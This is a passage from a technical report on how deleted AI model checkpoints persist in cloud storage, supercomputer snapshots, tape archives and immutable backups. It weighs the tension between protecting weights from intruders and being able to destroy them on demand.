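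Azure can keep a deleted blob indefinitely when soft delete and versioning are both on. With soft delete alone, an ordinary delete starts the soft-delete period, for example seven days, and the blob disappears when the period ends. Microsoft's *Blob versioning* explains that if versioning is on as well, the deleted blob becomes a previous version and the soft-delete period doesn't apply to it. That version stays until a person or a lifecycle rule deletes it, which starts the seven-day period.

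An engineer may lack permission to delete every version of a checkpoint. Azure's standard Contributor role for blob data allows deleting the current version of a blob, but deleting a previous version requires the Owner role. A nightly cleanup program with only the Contributor role can therefore report success while every checkpoint remains stored as a previous version.

Azure also has blob snapshots, which are read-only copies that a person or program makes at a chosen moment. Deleting a blob that has snapshots requires deleting the snapshots too. With soft delete on and versioning off, Azure makes a soft-deleted snapshot whenever someone overwrites a blob, and Microsoft notes that its logs don't record this.

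Microsoft gives administrators more ways to bypass soft delete than Google does. Microsoft describes a permanent-delete option that administrators can enable for soft-deleted versions and snapshots, and has published a script that clears soft-deleted blobs after an administrator turns soft delete off.

| Feature | Default | How long deleted data stay restorable | Earlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|
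| S3 versioning | Off | No limit without a lifecycle rule | By version ID |
| Google soft delete | On, 7 days | 7 to 90 days | Not possible |
| Azure soft delete | On or off, depending on how the account was made | 1 to 365 days | Possible for administrators |
| Azure versioning | Off | No limit without a lifecycle rule | By version ID, with the Owner role |

Azure's replication also differs from Amazon's. When someone deletes a blob in the first account, Azure replicates the deletion to the second, so the blob disappears from view in both accounts while its previous versions remain in both. Azure gives the copies in the second account new version IDs, so an engineer can't use a list of IDs saved from the first account to delete them.

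### A dated example

This example uses an invented laboratory with ordinary settings. Its main bucket is in Virginia, with versioning on and a lifecycle rule that removes noncurrent versions after 30 days. S3 replicates the bucket to Oregon under the default settings, and the Oregon bucket has no lifecycle rules. Every Sunday a backup program copies all the files visible in the Virginia bucket to a separate system, which deletes each backup after 90 days. The engineer deletes the checkpoint in Virginia on Wednesday 17 June 2026, at 10:30 UTC, two weeks after the upload.

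| Date | What happens | Recoverable copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | The copying job uploads the checkpoint to Virginia, and S3 copies it to Oregon | 2 |
| 7 June | The first backup includes the checkpoint | 3 |
| 14 June | The second backup includes it too | 4 |
| 17 June | The engineer deletes it, and S3 adds 512 delete markers in Virginia | 4 |
| 18 July | S3 removes the noncurrent versions in Virginia | 3 |
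| 5 September | The backup system deletes the first backup | 2 |
| 12 September | The backup system deletes the second backup | 1 |
| No date | The Oregon copy remains | 1 |

The engineer's deletion started the 30-day countdown in Virginia and kept the checkpoint out of later backups, but it did not reduce the number of recoverable copies that day. The checkpoint will never be fully deleted, because nothing will remove the Oregon copy.

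The Oregon copy is also the easiest to steal. S3 didn't replicate the delete markers, so the shards in Oregon are still current versions. They appear in an ordinary listing, and anyone with permission to read the bucket can download them without restoring anything. If the backup program had copied from Oregon instead of Virginia, it would have kept backing up the checkpoint every Sunday after the deletion.

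Deleting by version ID in Virginia would have removed that copy on 17 June instead of 18 July, but would not have affected the other three copies. Replicating delete markers alone would have made things worse, because the Oregon bucket would have looked empty while still holding 4.5 TB. Without replicated delete markers, copying Virginia's 30-day rule to Oregon would have had no effect, because the Oregon shards would never have become noncurrent. With both changes, S3 would have cleared Oregon on 18 July or soon afterwards, and the last recoverable copy would have been the backup that expires on 12 September.

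Even that arrangement fails if a lifecycle rule performs the original deletion, because S3 does not replicate the delete markers that lifecycle rules create. A laboratory that rotates its checkpoints is quite likely to use such a rule, and it then needs the same expiration rule in Oregon as in Virginia. Otherwise, the Oregon bucket would keep every checkpoint of the run, while the Virginia bucket kept only the most recent ones. For the flagship's main training, Oregon would hold 1,800 checkpoints, or 8.2 PB.

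On Google Cloud, with versioning and a similar 30-day rule, the deleted shards would remain as noncurrent versions for 30 days and then, under the default setting, as soft-deleted objects for another seven. The copy in the main bucket would therefore last until about 24 July.

### Why not switch it all off?

Google Cloud offers versioning, replication and soft delete to customers who worry that their software or users might delete or replace objects by mistake, and AWS and Microsoft also mention malicious deletion. A security team might want to keep checkpoints in buckets without these features because of this timeline, but it would lose that protection. The providers charge for every extra copy, so they have a financial interest in advising customers to keep more of them, but the danger they describe is real.

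The AWS script for deleting every version, for example, selects objects by the beginning of their names. An engineer who runs it on "step-20000" to remove an early milestone will also remove "step-200000", unless the step numbers in the names all have the same number of digits. In the flagship's phase 1, the checkpoint at step 200,000 finally got the run past a series of loss spikes. Versioning would not have protected that checkpoint, because the script deletes versions permanently, but a replica would have. If the engineer had made the same mistake with an ordinary delete, versioning would have been enough.

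An intruder could do far more damage by deleting a laboratory's recent checkpoints than an engineer would by deleting files accidentally, and might demand money not to do it. Versioning and soft delete offer limited protection against someone with administrator rights, who can delete by version ID or switch soft delete off first. Some companies therefore add locks that prevent deletion until a retention period ends, but these also stop the owner from destroying a checkpoint early.

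The stronger case is for keeping the safeguards and giving each one an end date. A laboratory that loses the newest checkpoints of an active run will find out within hours, when it next needs one, so a few days of protection would cover most accidents with rolling checkpoints. Milestones need longer protection because months can pass before anyone opens one. Google and Microsoft both suggest putting short-lived or frequently overwritten data in separate storage with fewer safeguards. That advice only partly suits rolling checkpoints, because losing them mid-run would be expensive, but separate storage would still let a laboratory protect them for a shorter period than its milestones.

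### Checks that would have found the leftovers

The engineer in the example could have found the Virginia copy on 17 June by listing the bucket's versions instead of its objects, which would have shown 512 delete markers and 512 noncurrent versions. On Google Cloud, the listing has to include soft-deleted objects, and on Azure it has to include previous versions, snapshots and soft-deleted blobs. Azure's response to a delete request also includes a field that is true if the deletion was permanent and false if it was soft. A cleanup program can record this value for every shard.

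To find the Oregon copy, the engineer would have had to read the Virginia bucket's replication rules. Each rule names the bucket that receives the copies, and AWS requires rules in the current format to specify whether S3 replicates delete markers. The engineer would then have had to read the receiving bucket's lifecycle rules to check whether they were enabled, whether they covered the checkpoint's object names, and whether any kept a minimum number of versions.

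When a company directs replication to a new bucket, S3 leaves the copies it has already made in the old one. The current replication rules may therefore not include every bucket that holds a copy, so a laboratory should search all its buckets for the checkpoint's name. AWS's Storage Lens tool counts current and noncurrent versions across a whole organization and finds unfinished uploads. It would also show if a bucket in Oregon held hundreds of terabytes more than the bucket it copies.

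Unfinished uploads have to be listed separately, one bucket at a time. On CoreWeave's storage, at least, one sign of them is a bucket that looks empty but can't be deleted because the system reports that it still has something in it. Backups also need a separate check, because a backup system outside S3 won't appear in any of Amazon's tools. The engineer would have to find the backups of 7 and 14 June in the backup system's catalog and either delete the checkpoint from them or record that the last one expires on 12 September.

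## Supercomputing centres: snapshots, purged scratch space and tape

Many academic and government teams train models on shared supercomputers. Cloud customers can set the deletion rules for their own buckets, but on a shared machine the computing centre sets most of the rules, which differ by type of storage.

Large centres typically offer three kinds of storage. Scratch space is fast and meant for jobs in progress, and training software writes its checkpoints there because thousands of processors can save at once. Project space is slower and lets a team share files until its project ends. A tape archive holds data that nobody expects to need soon, at low cost and often for many years.

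Private clusters use much of the same software as supercomputing centres. The Ling Team timed its checkpoints on the GPFS file system, which NERSC, an American government computing centre in California, also uses for its project space.

### The rules at three centres

The rules below apply to Frontier at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee, Perlmutter at NERSC, and Isambard-AI at the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) in England. They come from OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers*, NERSC's data policy and quota pages, and BriCS's *Storage spaces*. The quotas are defaults.

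| | Oak Ridge | NERSC | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch quota | 50 TB | 20 TB | 5.5 TB |
| Scratch purge | After 90 days without use | After 8 weeks without use, when space runs short | After 60 days without use, or at project end |
| Project space | 50 GB | 20 TB | 220 TB |
| Snapshots | Home and project space: hourly, daily and weekly | Home and project space: kept 7 days | None listed |
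| Archive | 200 TB | 1 TB | None |
| After a project ends | Keeps unpurged areas 90 days, then may delete | Keeps project space over a year; no plans to delete tape | Deletes everything |

A full checkpoint of the K2-Horizon flagship takes about 4.5 TB, so the scratch quota would hold about 11 at Oak Ridge, four at NERSC and one at Isambard-AI. The flagship needed a rolling window of 17 checkpoints. A team with a model that size would have to ask for more space or move checkpoints out of scratch soon after saving them, and every move creates a copy that is subject to different rules.

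### What a purge removes

A purge is an automatic job that deletes scratch files nobody has used for a set time. Reading a file counts as use, so an evaluation job that loads an old checkpoint every month will preserve it indefinitely. A thief who copies the checkpoint may also delay its deletion. A purge is most likely to delete files that everyone has forgotten, so it is a good remedy for the leftover training checkpoints that worried RAND, as long as they are in scratch.

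A file can be deleted once its purge period ends, but it may last much longer. NERSC's *Perlmutter Scratch* explains that purging starts only when file system usage passes a certain threshold and stops when usage falls below it. NERSC may also set a cutoff longer than eight weeks to remove the oldest files first. Oak Ridge purges continuously but grants temporary exemptions.

Isambard-AI's rule for deleting scratch files is unclear. BriCS warns users that it deletes scratch files after 60 days without use, but its retention table applies that limit only to another machine, Isambard 3, and lists the project's end date as the limit for Isambard-AI. A cautious team would copy anything it needs off scratch within 60 days and delete anything sensitive itself.

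NERSC documents its purges more thoroughly than the other two. It lists the files eligible for purging, rechecks each one before deleting it, and keeps a dated record of the purged files' names and ages. A team could use that record to show when a checkpoint was deleted from scratch, but not that copies elsewhere were deleted.

Purges of scratch space give users a reason to copy files to project space or tape, where the copies remain after the originals are deleted. All three centres tell users to copy important scratch files elsewhere, and a researcher who isn't sure whether a checkpoint matters will probably copy it.

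### How a snapshot keeps a deleted file

A file system snapshot records which disk blocks held each file's contents at one moment. It takes almost no space at first because it shares those blocks with the live files. When someone deletes a checkpoint, the file system removes its name from the live directory but can't reuse the blocks until every snapshot that refers to them has expired. Until then, anyone who could read the original can usually copy it from the snapshot, much as versioning lets the owner of a cloud bucket recover a deleted object.

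A deleted file stays recoverable until the last snapshot containing it expires, so its real deletion date can depend heavily on the day someone deletes it. According to INL's *High Performance Computing*, Idaho National Laboratory keeps hourly snapshots for eight days, Friday snapshots for 31 days, and a snapshot from the last Friday of each month for 17 weeks. Suppose a researcher there saves a checkpoint on Monday 22 June 2026. If she deletes it on Thursday, the last snapshot containing it expires on 3 July. If she waits until Saturday, Friday's monthly snapshot will contain it, and the checkpoint will stay recoverable until 23 October.

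Users generally can't shorten these periods. NERSC's *Community File System (CFS)* says users can copy files out of a snapshot but can't edit or delete them there. The snapshot folder also doesn't appear in ordinary listings or `find` results, so people searching for leftover checkpoints will miss it unless they know to look there.

Oak Ridge's snapshots matter less for large models because they cover only home and project directories, which have 50 GB quotas. The flagship's weights would exceed that quota even when compressed to 4 bits per weight, but the 16-bit weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take only 14 GB. Oak Ridge keeps hourly snapshots for a day and daily ones for a week but gives no expiry for weekly ones, so a user can't work out a final deletion date from the published schedule.

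The *Data Retention Policy* of GWDG, a German research computing centre, gives temporary workspaces an expiry date but lets users restore the data for up to a month afterwards.

Written policies can also be out of date. NERSC's data policy still describes roughly monthly tape backups of home directories, kept for six months. In a separate notice, NERSC announced that it would stop making them automatically on 31 July 2025 and keep only the seven days of snapshots. A team that used the policy page to find copies to delete would look for a backup that no longer exists, which is harmless. Missing a backup that the centre had added would be worse.

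### Why deleted data stay on tape

A tape drive writes data in sequence along the tape and can't easily fill a gap in the middle. The archive keeps a catalog of which tape holds each file and where the file starts. Deleting an archived file usually removes its catalog entry but leaves the data on the tape. When deleted files take up enough of a tape, the archive software copies the remaining files to another tape and marks the old one for reuse. The deleted data stay on the old tape until new data overwrite them or someone erases or destroys the tape.

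That can take years. An LTO-9 cartridge, a common modern type, holds 18 TB before compression. The flagship's 16-bit weights would fill about 4% of it, so deleting them would give the operator little reason to rewrite the tape. An ordinary user could no longer retrieve the file, but someone with the cartridge, a suitable drive and an old backup of the catalog might still be able to.

Kronos, Oak Ridge's archive, keeps files on disk and automatically copies them to tape, except for files larger than 45 TB. Training software splits checkpoints into much smaller pieces, so an uploaded checkpoint normally has two copies, one on disk and one on tape. NERSC's archive writes one copy by default. NERSC says it has never deleted archived files for lack of space and would contact the owners if it had to.

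Closing an archive doesn't necessarily destroy the data in it. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) shut down its previous tape system on 31 January 2025 and can no longer retrieve data that users left there, but it does not say what happened to the tapes. A security officer would still want to know where they went, because the data may still be on them.

### Following one checkpoint after its project ends

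Suppose a project at NERSC keeps a full copy of a flagship checkpoint in scratch, another in project space, and the 16-bit weights on tape, where their 758 GB fits within the default quota. NERSC allocates resources by the year, and this project isn't renewed. Its members keep their accounts through other projects, and nobody uses the checkpoint again.

The scratch copy becomes eligible for purging after eight weeks. Until then, its owner and NERSC's administrators can read it. The copy in project space lasts much longer:

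| Days after the project ends | What NERSC does | Who can read the copy in project space |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts a new allocation year without the project | Project members and administrators |
| 365 | Tells the lead researcher that it will archive the directory and remove it in 90 days | Project members and administrators |
| 395 | Makes the directory read-only | Project members and administrators |
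| 425 | Changes the directory's path | Administrators, and members who find the new path |
| 455 | Ends users' access and may remove the directory | Administrators, from disk or tape |

Project members can delete the checkpoint themselves until day 395. After that they can still read it and copy it elsewhere, but they need NERSC's help to delete it. A scheduled cleanup script would also fail after day 395, and from day 425 its path to the checkpoint would be wrong too.

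By the end there may be two copies on tape: the weights the team stored and the full checkpoint NERSC archived. Neither has an expiry date. NERSC lets a project's lead researcher request deletion of the project's data, and the lead should do this before the team disperses.

The number of administrators matters because file permissions don't restrict them. NERSC says that administrators with full system privileges can open or copy any file, that its consultants can assume a user's identity to solve problems, and that some of its vendors' support staff may also have administrative privileges. It says staff use these powers only in highly restricted situations, but a project team would still struggle to show that it met RAND's SL3 limit of 20 people able to copy the weights. NERSC lets users encrypt their files, which would prevent administrators from reading them as long as the key was stored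 elsewhere.

NERSC says it is semi-public and may prohibit or restrict proprietary and export-controlled data, so a company with secret weights is unlikely to choose it. The risk matters more for a university group that trains a capable model and hasn't yet decided whether to publish it.

Oak Ridge generally deletes data sooner. It keeps unpurged data for 90 days after a project ends or an account closes, after which it may delete the data but does not promise to. Its policy guide also allows the centre to transfer a departed user's data to people on the same or a similar project, so a checkpoint can pass to someone the original team did not choose. For sensitive projects, all data must be purged from the centre's systems within 30 days of the project's end. Export-controlled projects get no space in the tape archive, so they have no tape copy, which would be the slowest to disappear.

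Moving a checkpoint into Oak Ridge's archive can also weaken its protection. Globus, one of the transfer services OLCF supports, doesn't preserve file permissions. Files arrive readable by every user, so only the permissions on the surrounding directories stop other users from opening them. OLCF lists conflicting permissions for the archive's shared project directory, with one table excluding outsiders and another letting them read it, so a team needs to check the directory's actual permissions before sending a checkpoint there.

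Deletion takes the fewest steps on Isambard-AI. Members lose access when their project ends, and BriCS deletes whatever remains. There is no backup or archive to clear afterwards, so a team that forgot to copy its milestone checkpoints cannot recover them.

### The loss at Kyoto University

A storage system that deletes old files automatically can delete the wrong ones. In December 2021, a faulty backup script at Kyoto University deleted researchers' files from the supercomputer's storage over 43 hours. The university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) put the loss at about 77 TB, or 34 million files, belonging to 14 research groups. Four groups could not restore their files from backup.

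Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, took full responsibility. It explained the fault in a letter of apology, which The Stack translated. The script contained a command to delete log files more than ten days old, and a variable specified where to look. HPE renamed the variable to make the script easier to read, then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The shell, the program that executes such scripts, reads them a piece at a time, so it switched to the new version partway through. The renamed variable had no value at that point, so the command deleted files in the main storage area instead of the log directory.

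The script did not delete files updated in the previous 11 days. The lost data was about the size of the flagship's 17 rolling checkpoints combined. A similar fault would mostly leave an active run's newest checkpoints intact and delete the older milestones.

The repair also left users without new backups. Kyoto University stopped the backup program on 16 December and, according to its *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* (2022), began resuming backups only on 31 January.

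A developer can reduce this risk without giving up automatic deletion. A script can stop if a variable has no value or if it is about to delete far more data than usual. Listing files before purging them, as NERSC does, also gives owners a chance to notice a mistake. The developer can also move files to a holding area for a few days before deleting them, but they remain recoverable there, so the holding area needs its own deadline for deletion.

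### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

At least one company that keeps its model weights closed has allowed them onto a government supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that it would install OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado, a machine for national security research. Microsoft would help deploy them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).

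*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, reports that an OpenAI representative delivered the weights of the o3 model in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and accompanied by armed guards. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory confirmed, without mentioning the briefcases, that Venado was running o3 on a classified network as a shared resource for the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

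Keating says Venado moved to that network in August, while the laboratory said only "earlier this year". If Keating is right, the weights were on the machine for about three months before the move, and a full search for copies would have to include any storage or backups Venado used during that time.

Los Alamos did not say in either announcement when it would remove the weights or who would check. Department of Energy rules for classified systems may settle this. Any rule would have to cover the drives in the briefcases, the installed model, and any snapshots or backups of it. A classified network makes the weights harder for an outsider to steal, but it presumably also prevents OpenAI from logging in to check that they are gone.

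The same three laboratories also exchange the weights of a model they train together. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype in which each laboratory trains on its own data. Software then averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back for the next round. If every laboratory kept every average, 100 rounds would leave 300 copies. The laboratories cover data management and weight transfers in a single memorandum. It would be a sensible place to specify when each laboratory must delete the weights from old rounds.

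## Backups that cannot be deleted, and the need to destroy weights

Versioning and soft delete offer little protection against an intruder with administrator rights. Immutable backups are meant to survive such an intruder, because nobody, including the owner, can change or delete them before a set date. This becomes a problem if a court, a regulator or the laboratory's own safety staff decide that the weights must be destroyed.

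### Codefinger and UniSuper

Halcyon, a company that sells ransomware protection, gave the name Codefinger to an extortionist who attacked Amazon S3 customers. According to Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), the attacker used leaked or stolen credentials to re-encrypt customers' files with a key that only the attacker held. S3 uses keys of this kind without storing them, so AWS had no copy to give the victims. The attacker then scheduled the files for deletion within seven days and left a ransom note. The attack didn't exploit any flaw in S3. Halcyon knew of two victims.

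Halcyon said there was no known way to recover the data without paying, which seems too pessimistic. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), which appears to be an alert about the same campaign, notes that victims could restore their data if they had versioning on. Re-encrypting an object overwrites it, but a versioned bucket keeps the earlier version. AWS later announced that from 6 April 2026 it would disable this encryption option by default for new buckets and some existing ones.

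Versioning would not have helped if the stolen credentials also allowed the attacker to delete old versions or add a lifecycle rule that deletes them. A lock prevents both, but it doesn't prevent theft, and credentials that let someone re-encrypt a checkpoint also let them download it.

The Australian pension fund UniSuper lost data without being attacked. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reported that the fund's online services went down for nine days in May 2024 because Google's systems had deleted the cloud environment that ran them. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff had left one parameter blank when they set up the environment with an internal tool in early 2023. The tool assigned a one-year term by default, and the system deleted the environment when the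 term ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested.

The fund had duplicates in two places, but a single mistake deleted both, according to UniSuper (2024). In Investment Magazine's *An implausible planning scenario inside the UniSuper member services outage* (2024), UniSuper's chief executive says the deletion wiped two private clouds, while Google says it affected one private cloud that spanned two zones.

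UniSuper recovered because it had backups outside the deleted environment. Google says some were in its ordinary object storage in the same region, and UniSuper said it had backups with another provider. These copies survived because they were separate from the faulty system. A lock on a copy inside that system might not have protected it. iTnews reported in June 2024 that APRA, Australia's financial regulator, was pressing banks and funds to check their backup storage and deletion controls.

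### How S3 Object Lock works

Object Lock protects individual versions of an object, so it works only in buckets with versioning. Once someone enables it on a bucket, nobody can disable it or suspend versioning. Each locked version has a retain-until date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that an engineer can set this date for a single object or give the bucket a default retention period that S3 counts from each upload.

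S3 rejects requests to delete a locked version by its ID. An ordinary delete still succeeds, but it only adds a delete marker. If a bucket has a one-year default lock and the training software uses ordinary deletes on old checkpoints, S3 will keep them all, and the laboratory can't remove them until the locks expire.

A lock has one of two modes. In governance mode, people with a special permission can delete the version or shorten the lock. They have to state in the request that they are bypassing the lock, but the S3 website adds that statement automatically, so an administrator with the permission could delete a locked checkpoint there without noticing the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten the lock, not even the root user, who has full control of the account.

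A legal hold is a separate flag with no end date. Despite the name, a company can use one without any court being involved.

| Protection | When it ends | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | On the retain-until date | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | On the retain-until date | Nobody |
| Legal hold | When someone removes it | Anyone with permission to manage legal holds |

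A version can have both a retention date and a legal hold, and S3 protects it until both have ended. The permission to bypass governance mode doesn't override a legal hold.

In September 2026, AWS introduced a lock for cases where the owner doesn't yet know the end date (*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). The owner places an event hold on the object and chooses a duration, such as 14 days. While the hold is on, the retain-until date is always 14 days away. When someone releases the hold, the date stops moving, and the version can be deleted 14 days later. A laboratory could hold a checkpoint for as long as a training run needs it and release the hold when the run ends.

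People with the right permissions can still read and copy a version that nobody can delete, and they can extend its lock to up to 100 years. An intruder or a careless script could therefore make a checkpoint undeletable for a century. AWS's *Object Lock considerations* shows how to limit new locks with a bucket policy, using ten days as the example. This limit doesn't fully cover event holds, whose end date keeps moving after S3 has accepted the request, so AWS also advises restricting who can place them.

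Object Lock also doesn't protect the encryption key. If a customer encrypts a checkpoint with a key it manages in AWS's key service and someone deletes that key, the checkpoint may become unreadable while still locked.

### The equivalents at Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* describes a retention period that applies to every object in a bucket, including those already there. Its *Object Retention Lock* describes locks on individual objects. Microsoft lets customers lock a single version of a blob or a whole container, its name for a bucket. According to Microsoft's *Immutable storage overview*, a customer can extend a locked container policy at most five times.

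| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock that authorized staff can lift | Governance mode | Unlocked retention | Unlocked policy |
| Lock that nobody can lift | Compliance mode | Locked retention | Locked policy |
| Longest period | 100 years | 100 years | 400 years |
| Deleting the surrounding account or project | Deletes locked data | Possible once an owner removes a safeguard | Fails while the storage account holds locked blobs |

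Google's safeguard is a lien, which blocks deletion of the project that contains the bucket. In *How can i delete a bucket with retention policy?*, a thread on a Google forum, a customer who had locked a bucket asked how to unlock it. The reply said the customer could either wait for the objects' retention periods to end or delete the whole project.

Azure is stricter. Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* says that a customer can't delete a storage account while one of its containers holds blobs under an active lock. When Saini (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to remove a locked blob (*how to delete a Immutable blob storage*), a Microsoft moderator replied that the customer had to wait until the retention period expired.

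Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether unlocked policies protect against deletion. The overview says they do, but the page on containers says they don't. A laboratory that relies on one should test it with a file it does not need.

### Why a lock can't tell the owner from an intruder

A storage service allows or refuses a deletion based on the credentials behind the request, so an intruder with an administrator's stolen credentials can delete whatever the administrator can. To stop the intruder, the service has to refuse deletion requests from everyone with those credentials, including an owner with an urgent and lawful reason to destroy the data.

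A laboratory might need to destroy weights if an employee brought them in after stealing them from a competitor, if tests show that a model could help people build weapons, or if a regulator finds that the laboratory had no right to the training data. For most companies that lock their backups, the conflict between preventing deletion and needing to delete is mild. Microsoft lists financial and healthcare records as typical uses of locks, and the law often requires companies to keep those records for a fixed time. A developer has no comparable duty to keep most checkpoints, and a stolen checkpoint does more harm than stolen records.

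The conflict can be stated in terms of time. Let *L* be how long anyone has to wait before a lock allows deletion, *D* how long the laboratory takes to notice and stop an intruder who is waiting for locks to run out, and *R* how long the laboratory has to destroy a model once it must. A lock serves both purposes only if

D < L ≤ R

A 14-day lock satisfies both conditions if the laboratory notices intruders within a week and would have 30 days to destroy a model. If it might take three months to notice them, no lock can both outlast that delay and expire within the 30 days.

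### An order to destroy in month two

Suppose a laboratory uploads a 4.5 TB checkpoint to S3 on 1 March 2026 and locks it for one year. On 20 April, a regulator orders the laboratory to destroy the checkpoint within 30 days, but the lock has 315 days left.

If an engineer deletes the checkpoint without specifying a version ID, S3 returns a success response, and the laboratory might wrongly tell the regulator that it had complied. If the engineer tries to delete the versions by ID, the request fails. In governance mode, a colleague with the bypass permission could delete them the same day. In compliance mode, the laboratory has three options.

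It could wait for the lock to end and miss the deadline by 285 days. Meanwhile, it could withdraw everyone's permission to read the checkpoint, which would make theft harder, but an administrator could restore the permission. When the lock ends on 1 March 2027, the checkpoint can be deleted, but the lock's ending doesn't delete it.

The laboratory could instead close its AWS account, which AWS describes as the only way to delete an object in compliance mode before its retention period ends. It would also lose everything else in the account, possibly including the checkpoints of a training run in progress. It would lose much less if it had kept each model's backups in a separate account, but an intruder who took control of that account could also destroy the backups by closing it.

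If the laboratory encrypted the checkpoint with a key it controls, the last option is to destroy that key. The encrypted files would stay in the bucket until March, but nobody could read them. If other checkpoints depend on the same key, the laboratory first has to copy them and encrypt the copies with a new key. AWS delays destroying a key, but its *FSISEC10* explains that nobody can use the key during the delay.

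Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says a customer can't destroy a key version in Google's own key service until every locked object encrypted with it has passed its retention date. On AWS, the owner or an intruder who can delete the key can defeat the lock, but Google's rule prevents both from doing so. The laboratory could presumably still disable the key, which makes the checkpoint unreadable, but someone could enable it again.

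If S3 had replicated the checkpoint to a second bucket, the replica would have the same lock. If the replica used a different account or key, the laboratory would also have to close that account or destroy that key.

### Four compromises

Short locks suit rolling checkpoints, which need only a few days of protection. Locking every checkpoint can still take a lot of storage. If a run saved a 4.5 TB checkpoint every hour and locked each one for 14 days, it would accumulate 336 locked checkpoints, or about 1.5 PB. Locking one a day would take 63 TB, and an intruder who destroyed all the unlocked checkpoints could set the run back by about a day.

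Milestone checkpoints need protection for longer than a short lock lasts, and one remedy is to keep renewing the lock. AWS describes a weekly job that finds objects whose locks are about to expire and extends them. Such a job would also renew the lock on a checkpoint that the laboratory has to destroy, unless someone excludes it. An event hold keeps a checkpoint locked without a job. An intruder could release the hold but would then have to wait the full length of the lock before deleting the checkpoint, and S3 can send an alert when a hold is released. Short locks therefore make timely destruction possible, but the laboratory could lose the checkpoint if nobody acts on the alert.

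A laboratory would do better to put short locks on recent checkpoints and leave the release weights in governance mode than to lock only the release weights. Locking only the release weights keeps the number of undeletable copies small and protects the product of the whole run, which would be the laboratory's most damaging loss. But a developer that sells access to a model already has copies of the finished weights on many servers, while an active run may depend on a handful of recent checkpoints that this rule leaves unprotected. An order to destroy a model would also almost certainly cover the release weights, which the laboratory could not delete until the lock expired.

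Holding the keys separately comes closer to solving the problem. The laboratory keeps a locked copy in compliance mode and gives control of its key to people who can't administer the storage. An intruder who takes over the storage can't delete the data or the key, and the laboratory can destroy the model by destroying the key. AWS now lets customers use their own keys for its isolated backup vaults, which would suit this arrangement. On Google's storage, a laboratory could avoid the restriction on destroying keys by encrypting the checkpoint before uploading it. An intruder who reaches the key's administrators, or an administrator who makes a mistake, can still make the backup useless. A spare copy of the key reduces that danger, but the laboratory must then destroy the spare as well to delete the model.

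Requiring several people to approve a deletion mirrors RAND's SL3 rule for copying weights. S3 can approximate this by combining governance mode with a legal hold. AWS suggests letting the legal team manage the holds while the IT team manages storage. To delete a checkpoint early, someone from the legal team must then remove the hold and someone from the IT team must bypass the lock, so one stolen password isn't enough. If both agree, the laboratory can destroy a model the same day.

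The laboratory could still suffer a loss under that arrangement, because an intruder who controls the whole account can grant themselves both permissions. The arrangement can also delay destruction if either team refuses or has nobody available, so each needs a deputy. Requiring two people to approve the destruction of a separately held key would fix the first weakness, as long as neither approver, nor the storage account's administrator, can change who has to approve.

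## What cloud providers do and promise after a customer deletes a model

Once an engineer has deleted every version of a checkpoint and any soft-delete period has ended, nobody at the laboratory can see or restore it. The provider may still have copies on the drives that held the shards and in its internal backups. The laboratory can't check for these copies, so it depends on what the provider publishes about its systems and promises in its contract.

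### Google's deletion pipeline

In *Data deletion on Google Cloud*, Google Cloud (2024) describes what happens after a deletion request and commits to finishing within about 180 days.

Google first marks the data for deletion, usually immediately and ideally within 24 hours. Depending on the service, it may then keep the data recoverable for up to 30 days in case the request was a mistake. If a customer deletes a whole project, Google signals every product holding the project's data to suspend it. When the recovery period ends, Google signals the products to start deleting and repeats the signal if a product doesn't acknowledge it.

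Next, Google removes the data from its active systems, the servers that customers' programs use. Most products mark the space as free and overwrite it over time. Bigtable, one of Google's databases, stores data in huge tables and would have to rewrite a table to remove a single entry, so it clears out deleted entries in batches. Google says this stage generally takes about two months from the request, which is typically enough time for two major rounds of clearing.

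In Cloud Storage, where a laboratory would probably keep its checkpoints, Google also destroys the encryption keys, which can make the data unreadable before it is overwritten. Google doesn't describe the same step for the disks of rented virtual machines, so a checkpoint copied to one may stay readable for longer.

Backups take the longest to delete. Google copies its active systems every day, week and month into snapshots that mix many customers' data. Once a checkpoint is deleted from the active systems, new snapshots leave it out, but old ones remain until they expire, up to six months after the deletion request. Destroying the encryption key would make the checkpoint unreadable in those snapshots too, but Google says only that this "might occur" before the backup expires, so a cautious laboratory should plan for the full six months. Google Cloud gave the same figures of two and six months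 in 2018.

The American standards agency, NIST, has published a simpler model of cloud deletion, in which the provider blocks new attempts to read an object, lets downloads in progress finish, and then deletes the object. A thief already copying a 9 GB shard would therefore get all of it. The model assumes that the provider either keeps no extra copies or deletes them all at the same time, but Google's backups can outlast the active copy by about four months.

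### When the 180 days begin

Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* contractually requires Google to delete data that a customer has deleted "as soon as reasonably practicable and within a maximum period of 180 days", unless the law requires Google to keep it. This duty applies only once the customer can no longer recover the data.

Suppose an engineer deletes a checkpoint on 1 June 2026 from a bucket with Google's default seven days of soft delete. The laboratory can restore it until 8 June, so Google's 180 days to delete the data start then and end on 5 December, not 28 November. If the bucket has versioning and no lifecycle rule, an ordinary delete never starts the 180 days, because the laboratory can always recover the old version.

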